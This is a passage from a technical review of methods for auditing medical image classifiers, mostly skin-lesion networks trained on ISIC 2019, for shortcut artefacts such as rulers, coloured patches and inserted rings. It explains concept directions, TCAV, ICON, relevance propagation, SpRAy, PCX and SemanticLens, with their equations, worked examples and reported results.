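The same direction can help an auditor label a large archive, because a computer can use it to list likely ruler images first. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, as part of a larger framework for finding and repairing shortcuts. They used four medical datasets, with some artefacts already in the images and others inserted for the study.

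| Dataset | Task | Size | Natural artefacts | Inserted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Eight types of skin lesion | 25,331 images | Coloured patch, ruler, skin marker, reflection | Black ring, as if seen through a microscope, on 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir | Disease or no disease in endoscopy | 10,662 images | Insertion tube | Timestamp on 10% of diseased cases |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart on chest radiographs | 28,878 images | Pacemaker | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
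| PTB-XL | Heart conditions from electrical traces | 21,837 records | None | Constant signal in one lead for the first second, in 50% of cases of one condition |

For the images, they trained VGG16, the deeper convolutional network ResNet50, and a vision transformer. All three networks learned the inserted ring as a shortcut. When they put the ring on every skin image in the test set, VGG16's accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, and the share of non-melanoma lesions it called melanoma rose from 4% to 88%.

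To rank images, Pahde and colleagues project each image's activations onto the direction $h$:

$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

They use the probe's weights here rather than the pattern-based direction because the aim is to separate images with the artefact from images without it, and the probe is trained to do that. In the two-neuron example, weights along $(1,-1)$ separate the images perfectly, while $(1,0)$ scores a bright photograph without a ruler higher than a dim one with a ruler.

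They measured ranking quality on unseen images by AUC and average precision. To calculate average precision, one goes down the ranking, notes at each image with the artefact what share of the images so far have it, and averages those shares. Average precision is stricter than AUC when the artefact is rare. The best single neuron in the fourth convolutional layer of VGG16 had an AUC of 0.91 for rulers but an average precision of only 0.31.

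The table gives average precision in VGG16, with the concept direction first and the best single neuron second.

| Artefact | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 0.99 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| Ruler | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.56 |
| Inserted ring | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
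| Timestamp | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.41 |
| Brightness | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.47 |

Across all three networks, the direction detected the artefact better than a single neuron in 50 of the 54 combinations of artefact and layer. A network can spread one feature over several neurons, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated features, so a weighted combination of neurons is usually more accurate. One exception was in the last block of ResNet50, where a single neuron detected pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the direction.

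The best layer to test depends on the artefact. In VGG16, the ring and timestamp were easiest to find in layer 4, and the ruler and pacemaker in layer 10. The pacemaker direction was almost useless at layer 4, so an auditor who tests only one layer can wrongly conclude that the network does not encode the cue.

Some apparent mistakes were images containing artefacts that the human labellers had missed. Among the images without a ruler label, those that scored in the top 1% contained rulers, and the same happened with pacemakers and with a barely visible trace of surgical ink. Since the evaluation counted these images as errors, the figures for natural artefacts are probably a little too low.

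Pahde and colleagues use the images found this way to improve the labels. They start with a small set of known artefact images, fit a direction, inspect the highest-scoring unlabelled images, correct the labels and fit the direction again. They repeat this until the labels stop changing. A person still has to check the highest-scoring images, but not the whole archive.

They also trace the score $s(x)$ back to the pixels to find which parts of the image produce it. For the timestamp, the map covered much of the text. For the ring, it covered only the inner border of the black area, so the networks apparently responded to a circular edge rather than to the black surround that a person would notice. The best layer for locating an artefact was not always the best for finding images that contain it.

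A good ranking shows that a network encodes an artefact, but not whether the network uses it. Pahde and colleagues report TCAV scores to measure use, but the scores are a poor guide to how much an artefact affects a network's predictions. The ring reduced accuracy about equally in VGG16 and ResNet50 (ResNet50's fell from 87% to 28%), yet VGG16's TCAV score was 0.34 away from the neutral value of 0.5, and ResNet50's was less than 0.2 away. In the network for heart traces, the distance was only 0.06, although the inserted signal raised the false-positive rate for the affected condition from 0% to 43%.

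This may be partly because TCAV counts only the sign of each change. A tiny increase on every image gives a score of 1, while large changes whose sign varies between images can give 0.5. A score far from 0.5 is therefore a good reason to edit some images and measure the effect, but a score close to 0.5 is weak evidence that the network ignores the cue.

### What correlated labels do to the audit

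The more serious objection is Rane and colleagues' argument that probes and concept directions share a basic flaw, because they examine one cue at a time. If rulers and melanoma tend to appear together in the audit images, whatever a network computes about melanoma will also help to predict rulers. This raises the probe's score for rulers even if the network doesn't use them. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a relevant variable, it attributes some of that variable's effect to the variables correlated with it.

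In the ISIC 2019 dataset, Rane and colleagues find correlations of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, 0.22 between reddened skin and nevi, and 0.16 between reflections and benign keratosis. These correlations are modest, but an auditor who assembles a small set of examples by hand can easily introduce stronger ones.

Three of the people who made this criticism, including Pahde, also worked on pattern-based directions. They propose a remedy called Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON) in an August 2026 preprint.

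### How ICON divides up the variance

ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each cue accounts for, with all the other cues and the diagnosis included in the same calculation. It starts from two tables, $H$ and $C$, each with one row per image. $H$ has a column for each neuron in the layer, and $C$ has a column for each labelled artefact and each diagnosis. Every column is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

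The calculation first looks for patterns that the two tables share, using a standard technique called partial least squares. It chooses a weighted mix of neurons, $u$, and a weighted mix of labels, $v$, so that the two mixes vary together as much as possible:

$$\max_{u,v} \operatorname{Cov}(Hu, Cv) \quad \text{with } \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

It then subtracts from each table what its mix accounts for and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. Because the successive neuron mixes are uncorrelated, their contributions to the variance simply add up. With $h_i$ for the values of the $i$th neuron mix, the share of the layer's variance that the labels explain through that mix is

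$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \operatorname{Var}(h_i)\, R_i^2}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

where $\gamma_i$ records how strongly each neuron follows the mix, and $R_i^2$ is the fraction of the mix's variance that the labels can predict. Whatever remains after adding up all the shares is the unexplained part of the layer.

ICON then divides each share among the individual labels. Because correlated labels explain some of the same variance, it ranks the labels by their squared weights in $v$, predicts $h_i$ from the top label alone, and then adds the others one by one. Each label gets credit only for the extra variance it explains, so variance that several labels could explain is credited to the highest-ranked one.

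Suppose a classifier ignores an inserted ring, and its melanoma score correlates at 0.7 with the true diagnosis. In the audit images, the ring and melanoma correlate at 0.9. Considered alone, the ring appears to explain $(0.7 \times 0.9)^2$, or 40%, of the variance in the score. ICON credits the diagnosis first, with 49% of the variance. The ring explains no additional variance, so its share is 0.

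The rule can understate the ring's influence when the classifier does use it. Suppose that, in standardised units, the score rises by 0.5 with the diagnosis and by 0.3 with the ring, so the ring has more than half as much influence as the lesion itself. With the same correlation of 0.9, the diagnosis again comes first and is credited with 59% of the variance, which leaves less than 2% for the ring. Rane and colleagues chose the rule deliberately to avoid false alarms. But a real shortcut is usually a cue that correlates with the diagnosis, so the rule can hide one if the audit images have the same bias as the training images.

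### How well ICON works

Rane and colleagues tested ICON where they knew the right answer, using simple images of coloured shapes generated from 16 adjustable attributes. They defined 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. They trained 90 small networks and measured each concept's true importance by changing the concept and recording how the activations responded. The error measure runs from 0, for a perfect match with the true importances, to 1, for no overlap.

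In the two hidden layers examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the final output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

Most of ICON's gain came from giving less importance to irrelevant concepts that were correlated with relevant ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant concepts grew at least eightfold, while the importance ICON gave them grew by at most a fifth. The error figures are somewhat unfair to probes and TCAV, whose scores are not shares of variance. ICON's error of 0.34 still means that it assigned about a third of the total importance to the wrong concepts.

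The clean skin network had never seen the inserted microscope ring, so any importance attributed to the ring was a false alarm. As the correlation between ring and melanoma in the audit images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the ring's share of the total importance across 18 labels (nine artefacts and nine diagnoses) reached 12% with the probe but stayed under 1% with ICON. An even split would give each label 5.6%.

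The pattern-based direction did not solve the problem. Rane and colleagues audited a network whose training images had the ring on 40% of melanomas and never included a timestamp. They tested it for the timestamp, using audit sets in which the timestamp coincided more and more often with the ring. The timestamp's TCAV score stayed at about 9% with the pattern-based direction, and varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets with the probe's weights. Its ICON score again stayed below 1%.

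ICON also has to detect a shortcut when there is one. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with the ring on 0% to 90% of melanomas, in steps of 10%, and audited all ten on the same images. ICON's score for the ring at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. This score is a share of what the labels explain, so it does not mean that the ring decided 43% of the diagnoses.

They measured reliance independently by how much balanced accuracy each network gained from having rings in its test images. This gain rose from 0.2 to 7 percentage points across the networks trained with rings. It reflects how much the ring helps when it appears only on melanomas, but not the harm when a ring appears on a nevus. That harm can be far greater, as the drop to 25% in the experiment by Pahde and colleagues showed.

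The results support ICON most clearly where ring and melanoma were only weakly correlated in the audit images. At a correlation of 0.30, ICON assigned the ring almost no share in the clean network and a large share in the networks that had learned it. At 0.94, a low score is less informative because the rule assigns nearly everything the two have in common to the diagnosis. The published tests do not include the hardest case for ICON, which is a network that relies on the ring and is audited on images where nearly every lesion with a ring is a melanoma. Until that case is tested, it would be better for auditors to use images in which the suspected cue is about equally common with every diagnosis. This would also remove much of the false credit that probes give.

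In the skin experiment, only the inserted artefacts could serve as a test of accuracy. The labels also included seven natural artefacts, such as rulers and coloured patches, but nobody knows how much the networks used them. Rane and colleagues have published their code, which should make the method easier for others to try. They recommend checking whatever ICON flags with separate tests, because it detects correlations without changing the image or the network.

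Like a probe, ICON is linear, so it can miss a cue that the network encodes nonlinearly. It also needs a label for every cue on every audit image, although a few hundred images seem to be enough. A large share of unexplained variance indicates that the labels leave a lot out. In the skin networks, the 18 labels left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer. This variance may come from ordinary lesion detail, nonlinear encoding, or an artefact that nobody thought to label, and ICON cannot separate these sources.

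## Finding unsuspected cues by clustering explanations and neurons

TCAV and ICON can test only labelled cues, and in Rane and colleagues' skin networks the labels left most of the variance unexplained. To find a cue that nobody has named, researchers group images by what the network computes from them, then look for what the images in a group have in common besides the diagnosis. They can also group the neurons. Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2024, and in a 2025 experiment researchers tried several of them on the same skin-lesion classifier.

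### Sorting images by their activations

The simplest search starts from one image and finds the others whose activations are closest to it. Bissoto and colleagues turned to this method after two standard ways of making heatmaps, pictures that mark the important pixels, had let them down. One failed on their complex network, and the other gave maps that were too coarse. They recorded an activation vector $a(x)$ for every image and ranked the images by their distance from a query image $q$:

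$$d(x,q) = \lVert a(x) - a(q) \rVert$$

When the query had dark corners, the nearest images shared an oval silhouette, though not all of them had dark corners. Dark corners, gel bubbles, ink and the border of a large lesion can all produce this silhouette. People would not normally include it in a list of artefacts to label.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried networks trained on images with a black box over the lesion. When the surroundings were visible, a query with hair brought up other images with hair, and a query with a patch brought up patches of similar colours. Another version replaced the surroundings with the average of the training images, which left little except the size and position of the box. The network could no longer see the patches, but it still grouped the images that had contained them because of where the box lay in the frame.

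A network trained on these nearly empty images reached an AUC of 0.67. Some of this performance may be legitimate, since dermatologists consider a lesion's size. But Bissoto and colleagues point out that no common guideline keeps sizes comparable between photographs, so the network may partly be relying on how the photographer framed the lesion.

The researchers chose queries that showed artefacts they already suspected, so the search was not blind. The distance between activations also reflects everything the network encodes, whether or not it affects the diagnosis.

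Searching for images with unusual activations doesn't require a query, but it can miss shortcuts altogether. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, showed this with CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They made two altered versions of the training set:

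- In one, they put a small square on a quarter of the aeroplane images, which made it a potential shortcut.
- In the other, they put the square on 10% of all images and relabelled those images as aeroplanes, as an attacker might do to plant a hidden trigger.

They then looked for outliers among the activations of images labelled as aeroplanes. This identified the attacker's images perfectly (AUC 1.0) but did no better than chance at finding the shortcut images. An aeroplane with a square in the corner still looks like an aeroplane, so it stands out less than a frog labelled as one. Similarly, a nevus beside a sticker should still look like a nevus. The experiment used a weak network, with an accuracy of about 49%, and an outlier test that considered only the direction of greatest variance, so it doesn't rule out better searches of the activations. The result does suggest examining how the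 network reached its answer as well as what it encoded.

### Dividing a score among neurons and pixels

Relevance measures how much a pixel or neuron contributed to one prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates it backwards from the classifier's score for one diagnosis. It divides that score among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its inputs, and continues down to the pixels.

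Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$ and receives activation $a_j$ from neuron $j$ through a connection with weight $w_{jk}$. The basic rule gives neuron $j$ a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs of neuron $k$. The second equation adds up the relevance that neuron $j$ receives from the layer above. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

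For example, suppose a tiny network has two input pixels, one on a ruler and one on the lesion, and two neurons. Neuron 1 has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.3 towards melanoma, and neuron 2 has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.9. Neuron 1 therefore has a relevance of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and neuron 2 has a relevance of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which add up to the melanoma score of 3.0. Neuron 1 is twice as active as neuron 2 but less relevant, because its weight is only a third as large.

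The next step divides these amounts between the pixels. The ruler pixel has the value 1 and the lesion pixel the value 2.

| | Input from ruler pixel | Input from lesion pixel | Relevance to ruler pixel | Relevance to lesion pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (relevance 1.2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Neuron 2 (relevance 1.8) | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Total | | | 1.26 | 1.74 |

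The two totals add up to 3.0. On this account, the ruler pixel contributed 42% of the melanoma score.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 has inputs of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the inputs receive relevances of 30 and −29. A common variant therefore gives extra weight to positive connections by replacing $w_{jk}$ with $w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+$, where $w_{jk}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the same inputs receive about 1.9 and −0.9. Anders and colleagues use this variant in the middle layers and other variants near the pixels and the output. The choice of rule changes the heatmap, even though the network and its prediction stay the same.

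Relevance comes closer than activation to showing which cues a network uses, because it depends on the weights that lead to the diagnosis. But it only divides up the score the network gave, and does not predict what the score would be without the ruler.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Each heatmap explains one prediction, and nobody can carefully study 25,331 heatmaps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. It revealed, among other shortcuts, that one classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

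1. The auditor picks one diagnosis and computes the relevance for that diagnosis in every image with that label. Mixing diagnoses would mostly produce one cluster per diagnosis.
2. A program measures how different each pair of relevance maps is and links each image to its nearest neighbours.
3. The program groups images that have many links among themselves and few to the rest.
4. It draws all the images as points on a flat map, with similar explanations close together.
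5. A person looks at the clusters, especially those far from the main group, and decides what the images in each have in common.

The distance in step 2 is often the cosine distance between relevance vectors $r$ and $r'$:

$$d(r,r') = 1 - \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r \rVert \lVert r' \rVert}$$

It compares how relevance is distributed across neurons, regardless of the total amount. In the two-neuron example, the image had relevances of (1.2, 1.8). Another image with (0.6, 0.9) would be at distance 0 because the two neurons contribute to its score in the same proportions. An image with (0.1, 2.0), where neuron 1 contributes almost nothing, would be at distance 0.14.

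Step 3 uses spectral clustering. If $A$ is the table of links between images and $D$ is a diagonal table with each image's total links, the program computes

$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

and finds the eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each image has one entry in each eigenvector, and these entries serve as its new coordinates. Images in the same closely linked group get similar coordinates, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can then separate the groups.

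A person still had to read the results for every class, which is impractical for a dataset with hundreds of classes. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score that ranks classes by how cleanly their clusters separate. The score compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and a high value suggests that the network reaches the same answer in very different ways.

They tested the ranking on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, by checking 103 classes by hand. Among the 20 highest-scoring classes, the score predicted well which ones contained a suspicious cue. Among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones, the score was close to useless. A few low-scoring classes did contain a suspicious cue, so a low score doesn't show that a class is free of them.

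A small test with known shortcuts gave similar results, with SpRAy finding most of the strong ones. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits and, for each network, coloured 20% of the examples of one digit. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images for six digits. For five of those, the network relied on the colour so heavily that its accuracy fell below 30% when every test digit had that colour. The sixth, the digit 1, was a doubtful lead because the colour did not mislead the network much. SpRAy missed the shortcut for the digit 8, although the network often misclassified coloured digits as 8s.

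### Coloured patches in the nevus class

Anders and colleagues also studied a VGG16 network that was trained on ISIC 2019 and classified 82% of held-out images correctly. They describe the coloured patches, which they call band-aids, as an already known problem of the nevus class. Their contribution was to show how the network represents the patches internally.

They fitted a concept direction to images with and without patches and mixed it into the activations of all the training images. Doing this at layer 10 raised the average probability of nevus from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11. When they used LRP to trace the patch direction back to the pixels, the maps from layer 10 highlighted the patches. The maps from layer 4 were more diffuse and sometimes included the mole.

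This shows that the network's later layers treat the patch direction as strong evidence for a nevus. It doesn't show how far an actual patch moves the activations in that direction, and the artificial push may well be larger. Nauta and colleagues' experiment with pasted patches measures the practical effect more directly.

Pahde and colleagues later ran SpRAy on a ResNet50 network using the nevus images in ISIC 2019, and the images with patches formed a clear, separate cluster. So SpRAy can find the best-documented shortcut in the archive without patch labels, at least in this network.

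### Searching a melanoma classifier in several ways

Pahde and colleagues made a fuller comparison on the melanoma class, again with ResNet50. They clustered images in two ways and neurons in two ways.

| What they clustered | Basis for comparison | Outlying groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Relevance of each pixel | Dark microscope ring |
| Images | Relevance of each neuron | Microscope ring, rulers |
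| Neurons | Response to one another's example images (DORA) | Rulers, white hair |
| Neurons | Relevance across all images | Rulers, bluish tint |

Pixel relevance missed the rulers because it compares heatmaps position by position. The ring is always around the edge, so heatmaps that highlight it look alike. A ruler can lie along any side and at any angle, so the images that contained one were scattered across the whole map.

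To compare neurons instead, Pahde and colleagues took the relevances after the third of the network's four blocks of layers and kept only the largest value in each channel. A neuron that detects ruler ticks then gets a similar value wherever the ruler is. With this change, the ruler images formed a cluster, and the ring cluster became more varied, presumably because its images no longer had to match so exactly.

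Researchers can instead cluster the neurons to look for ones that behave unlike the rest, then inspect the images that each unusual neuron responds to. DORA (Data-agnostic Representation Analysis) finds or generates images that strongly activate each neuron, records how strongly every other neuron responds to those images, and places neurons with similar responses close together. Neurons that detect pigment in various ways should end up near each other, and a few that respond to straight rows of ticks should lie apart.

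The other method lists each neuron's relevance for every melanoma image and computes the cosine distance between these lists. Two neurons are close if they contribute to the same diagnoses in similar proportions. DORA compares what neurons detect, while this method compares how the network uses them, which may be why only one of the two methods picked out the bluish tint.

Both methods work best when several neurons detect the same thing, so that they form a visible group. A neuron that detects both rulers and hair is harder to assign to a group, and harder for a person to interpret because its example images have no single feature in common.

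Clustering for other diagnoses gave further candidate cues. For benign keratosis, clustering images picked out reflections and skin markings, and clustering neurons picked out reflections and rulers. The ruler neurons were the same ones that stood out for melanoma. Neurons for rulers, white hairs or lines, and coloured patches also stood out for nevi. Since ruler neurons stood out for all three diagnoses, the melanoma cluster does not establish that this network treats a ruler as a sign of melanoma. Clusters show that a neuron plays an unusual part in the predictions, but not whether a ruler raises or lowers each score.

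A separate network was trained on data in which some melanoma images had inserted rings. The images with inserted rings formed one outlying cluster, and images with a different, naturally occurring kind of black circle formed another, so an auditor looking for the inserted rings would also have found the natural artefact.

### Shortcuts that look normal

All these searches favour unusual explanations, so they can miss common shortcuts. If a network uses a cue in half of its predictions for a diagnosis, the cue may not appear as an outlier. This happened in the heart traces, where half of the records with one condition carried an inserted signal and formed a cluster that did not stand out. It could also happen with skin images, because patches are common enough beside benign lesions in the ISIC archive that explanations based on them might look typical.

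Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, or PCX, reduce this problem by describing all the main ways in which a network reaches a diagnosis. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues introduced the method in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2024). It takes the neuron relevances $r$ of every image with the same diagnosis and models them as a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(r; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

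Each centre $\mu_k$ is a prototype, a typical pattern of relevance, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how much the images around it vary. The weight $\pi_k$ is the share of images that belong to the prototype. For each prototype, the auditor sees a few representative images and the neurons with the highest relevance. A shortcut behind half of the predictions should appear as a prototype with a large weight. In the heart traces, one prototype did cover the half with the inserted signal.

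On the nevus class, PCX found a prototype that relied on reddened skin, a cue the other searches had not picked out. Two neurons in the last block were closely associated with this cue. The finding fits the correlation between reddened skin and nevi that Rane and colleagues measured in ISIC 2019.

PCX can miss shortcuts. The auditor has to choose the number of prototypes, and if there are too few, a rare shortcut may be grouped into a prototype that mostly reflects sound reasoning. PCX also failed to isolate pacemakers in chest radiographs, where a neuron that seemed to respond to such objects was relevant in every prototype. SpRAy did better in that case, so it makes sense to run both.

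The choice of layer also matters. In the ImageNet experiments, simple cues such as a fixed border separated best at the pixel level, while a more complex cue separated best in a middle layer. Vision transformers are harder to search. The neurons that Pahde and colleagues examined in their transformer's last layer can have negative as well as positive activations, so a large value does not simply mean that a feature is present. They also judged that transformers lacked a reliable method for tracing relevance back to the pixels. The evidence for these searches is therefore stronger for convolutional networks.

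### What a person can tell from a cluster

A cluster can also stand out when the network's reasoning is sound. When Anders and colleagues examined the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, in which the network relied on men's bare upper bodies, ranked third out of 32. In a melanoma classifier, a rare but genuine sign of cancer could likewise form a small, isolated cluster, and an auditor who removed every outlier would remove it along with the shortcuts.

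The judgement is difficult for some of the skin results. Pahde and colleagues treat the bluish tint as an artefact, and a colour cast from the camera would be one. But blue-white structures are also one of the three signs in the short dermoscopy checklist, and a neuron could respond to both. Redness is also ambiguous. A heatmap can show that the network relied on the skin around a mole, but not whether it relied on redness, texture or sun damage. Ideally, a dermatologist would examine these clusters with someone who knows how the network was built.

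People may also be unable to recognise an unknown shortcut from explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on signals they had inserted, then assessed whether explanations would reveal those signals to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations included heatmaps, concept directions, and rankings of the training images most responsible for a prediction. All were ineffective when the signal was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also suggest that a network relied on a signal when it did not.

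Anders and colleagues also mention that others have altered networks to make their heatmaps show almost anything without changing the predictions. This matters most if the developer has something to hide, but it also makes a reassuring heatmap poor evidence that a classifier is sound.

Clustering should help with some of this, because a faint cue may be easier to notice across twenty images in a group than in one heatmap. The 2025 experiments give this some support. When Pahde and colleagues brightened some chest radiographs, the change was not apparent in the example images for individual neurons, but SpRAy put the brightened radiographs in a clear cluster of their own.

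However, Pahde and colleagues already knew about most of the artefacts they found, because they had inserted them or had labels for them. A ruler cluster is much easier to recognise when one expects rulers. Their results show that the clusters exist, but not how often someone without that knowledge would interpret them correctly, or how many harmless clusters that person would flag. A better test would give dermatologists clusters from several networks, only some of which were trained with a planted shortcut, and count both the shortcuts they found and their false alarms.

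## Labelling neurons with an image-text model: the SemanticLens audit of a melanoma detector

Clustering can pick out an unusual neuron, but a person then has to study its example images and decide what they have in common. Doing this for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 takes a long time. SemanticLens, a method from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), automates this step by comparing each neuron's example images with a list of written phrases. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used it to audit a melanoma detector and then tried to repair the faults they found. The preprint came out in January 2025, and Fraunhofer HHI (2025) gives 14 August as the publication date in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

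### Comparing pictures with words

The naming relies on a CLIP-type model (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. It trains on batches of $N$ images with their captions and, as *Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) describes it, learns to predict which of the $N \times N$ possible pairings actually occurred. With four images and four captions, four of the 16 possible pairings are right. Training moves the embeddings of the right pairs closer together and those of the wrong pairs further apart.

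Afterwards, the two networks can compare a photograph with a phrase that wasn't written for it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, $s(x,y)$, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used in SpRAy. It is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Dermoscopic images differ a lot from the everyday pictures that general CLIP models learn from. Radiologists' reports provide ready-made captions for X-rays, but *Data Alignment* points out that no such collection exists for dermatology. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) therefore used GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to write reports for 56,590 ISIC images. It then extracted short medical findings from the reports and trained a skin-specific CLIP model, WhyLesionCLIP, on the resulting 438,000 image-text pairs. Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP to label the neurons of their melanoma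 detector.

### From a neuron to a label

1. The auditor runs the test images through the classifier and averages each neuron's activation map to get one number per image. For each neuron $k$, the auditor keeps the $m$ images with the highest numbers.
2. A program crops each of these images to the part that activated the neuron. It traces the activation back to the pixels with relevance propagation, blurs the resulting heatmap, and keeps the area where the relevance exceeds 1% of its maximum.
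3. The image half of CLIP, $F$, embeds the cropped images $\mathcal{E}_k$. Their average represents the neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x)$$

4. The text half of CLIP embeds each phrase $t$ on a list, usually inside a short template such as "an image of a close up of a ruler". The program also embeds the template with the phrase left out, which gives the empty prompt $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$. The alignment between neuron and phrase is

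$$a_k(t) = s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

5. The neuron receives the phrase with the highest alignment, or no label if even that one falls below a threshold.

Suppose a neuron's embedding has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler", 0.24 to "blue-white veil" and 0.22 to the empty prompt, "an image of". Subtracting the empty prompt's similarity gives alignments of 0.09 and 0.02, so the neuron is labelled "ruler". The subtraction lowers every phrase's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which phrase scores highest. It only leaves a neuron unlabelled when no phrase is more similar to it than the empty prompt is.

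The subtraction matters more when an auditor uses the same scores to search for the neuron that best matches a phrase. One neuron might have a similarity of 0.30 to "ruler" and 0.28 to the empty prompt, while another has 0.27 and 0.15. The first neuron has the higher raw similarity to "ruler", but after subtraction the second scores higher, with 0.12 compared to 0.02.

For the audit itself, the phrases go into a list of valid concepts and a list of suspect ones. Each neuron gets two scores, its best alignment with any phrase on each list:

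$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{t \in \text{valid}} a_k(t), \qquad a_k^{\text{suspect}} = \max_{t \in \text{suspect}} a_k(t)$$

A person has to inspect any neuron that matches neither list. Relevance propagation then shows how much each neuron contributes to the melanoma score, so the auditor can concentrate on suspect neurons that affect the diagnosis. SemanticLens needs only a typed phrase for each cue, whereas TCAV and ICON need example images or image-by-image labels.

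### The audit of the melanoma detector

The detector was a VGG16 network with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations in each layer. Dreyer and colleagues trained it on ISIC 2019, merging the seven diagnoses other than melanoma into one class, "other". They wrote the valid list mostly from the ABCDE rule, together with signs of benign lesions and of other skin diseases. They based the suspect list on artefacts reported in earlier research.

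| Part of the list | Some of the phrases |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion, irregular dark streaks, atypical pigment network |
| Border | ragged border, scalloped border, ill-defined border |
| Colour | blue-white veil, shades of brown, milky-red globules |
| Diameter | large lesion, larger than 6mm |
| Evolution | bleeding, crusty surface, growing |
| Benign or another disease | regular border, uniform color, cherry angioma, vascular blush |
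| Suspect | measurement scale bar, blue coloured band-aid or patch, red skin, purple skin marker, hairs |

Some parts of the ABCDE rule are hard to test this way. Crusts and bleeding have to stand in for evolution, and cropping removes any surroundings that could indicate the diameter.

The lists also contain near-synonyms with opposite verdicts. "Vascular blush" and "white dots" count as valid signs, but "vascular skin" and "white spots" are suspect. A small difference between two text embeddings can therefore decide whether a neuron passes the audit. It would be useful to know how many verdicts would change if the lists were reworded.

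When Dreyer and colleagues plotted the neurons so that similar embeddings lay close together, neurons for irregular features, signs of melanoma and regular features fell in different areas. The network had neurons for several valid diagnostic signs, including a blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for benign lesions. It also had neurons for artefacts, including measurement scale bars (neuron 403), blue band-aids (neuron 508), which are the coloured patches in the children's images, and red skin (neuron 272). The red-skin and band-aid neurons contributed strongly to the score for "other". The scale-bar neurons contributed to both the "other" and melanoma scores, slightly more to melanoma.

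These results fit the known correlations in the archive and the ruler neurons that clustering had found for several diagnoses. But a neuron's importance score is its highest relevance on any test image, so one unusual photograph can determine it. The small difference for scale bars is therefore weak evidence that this network treats a ruler as a sign of melanoma.

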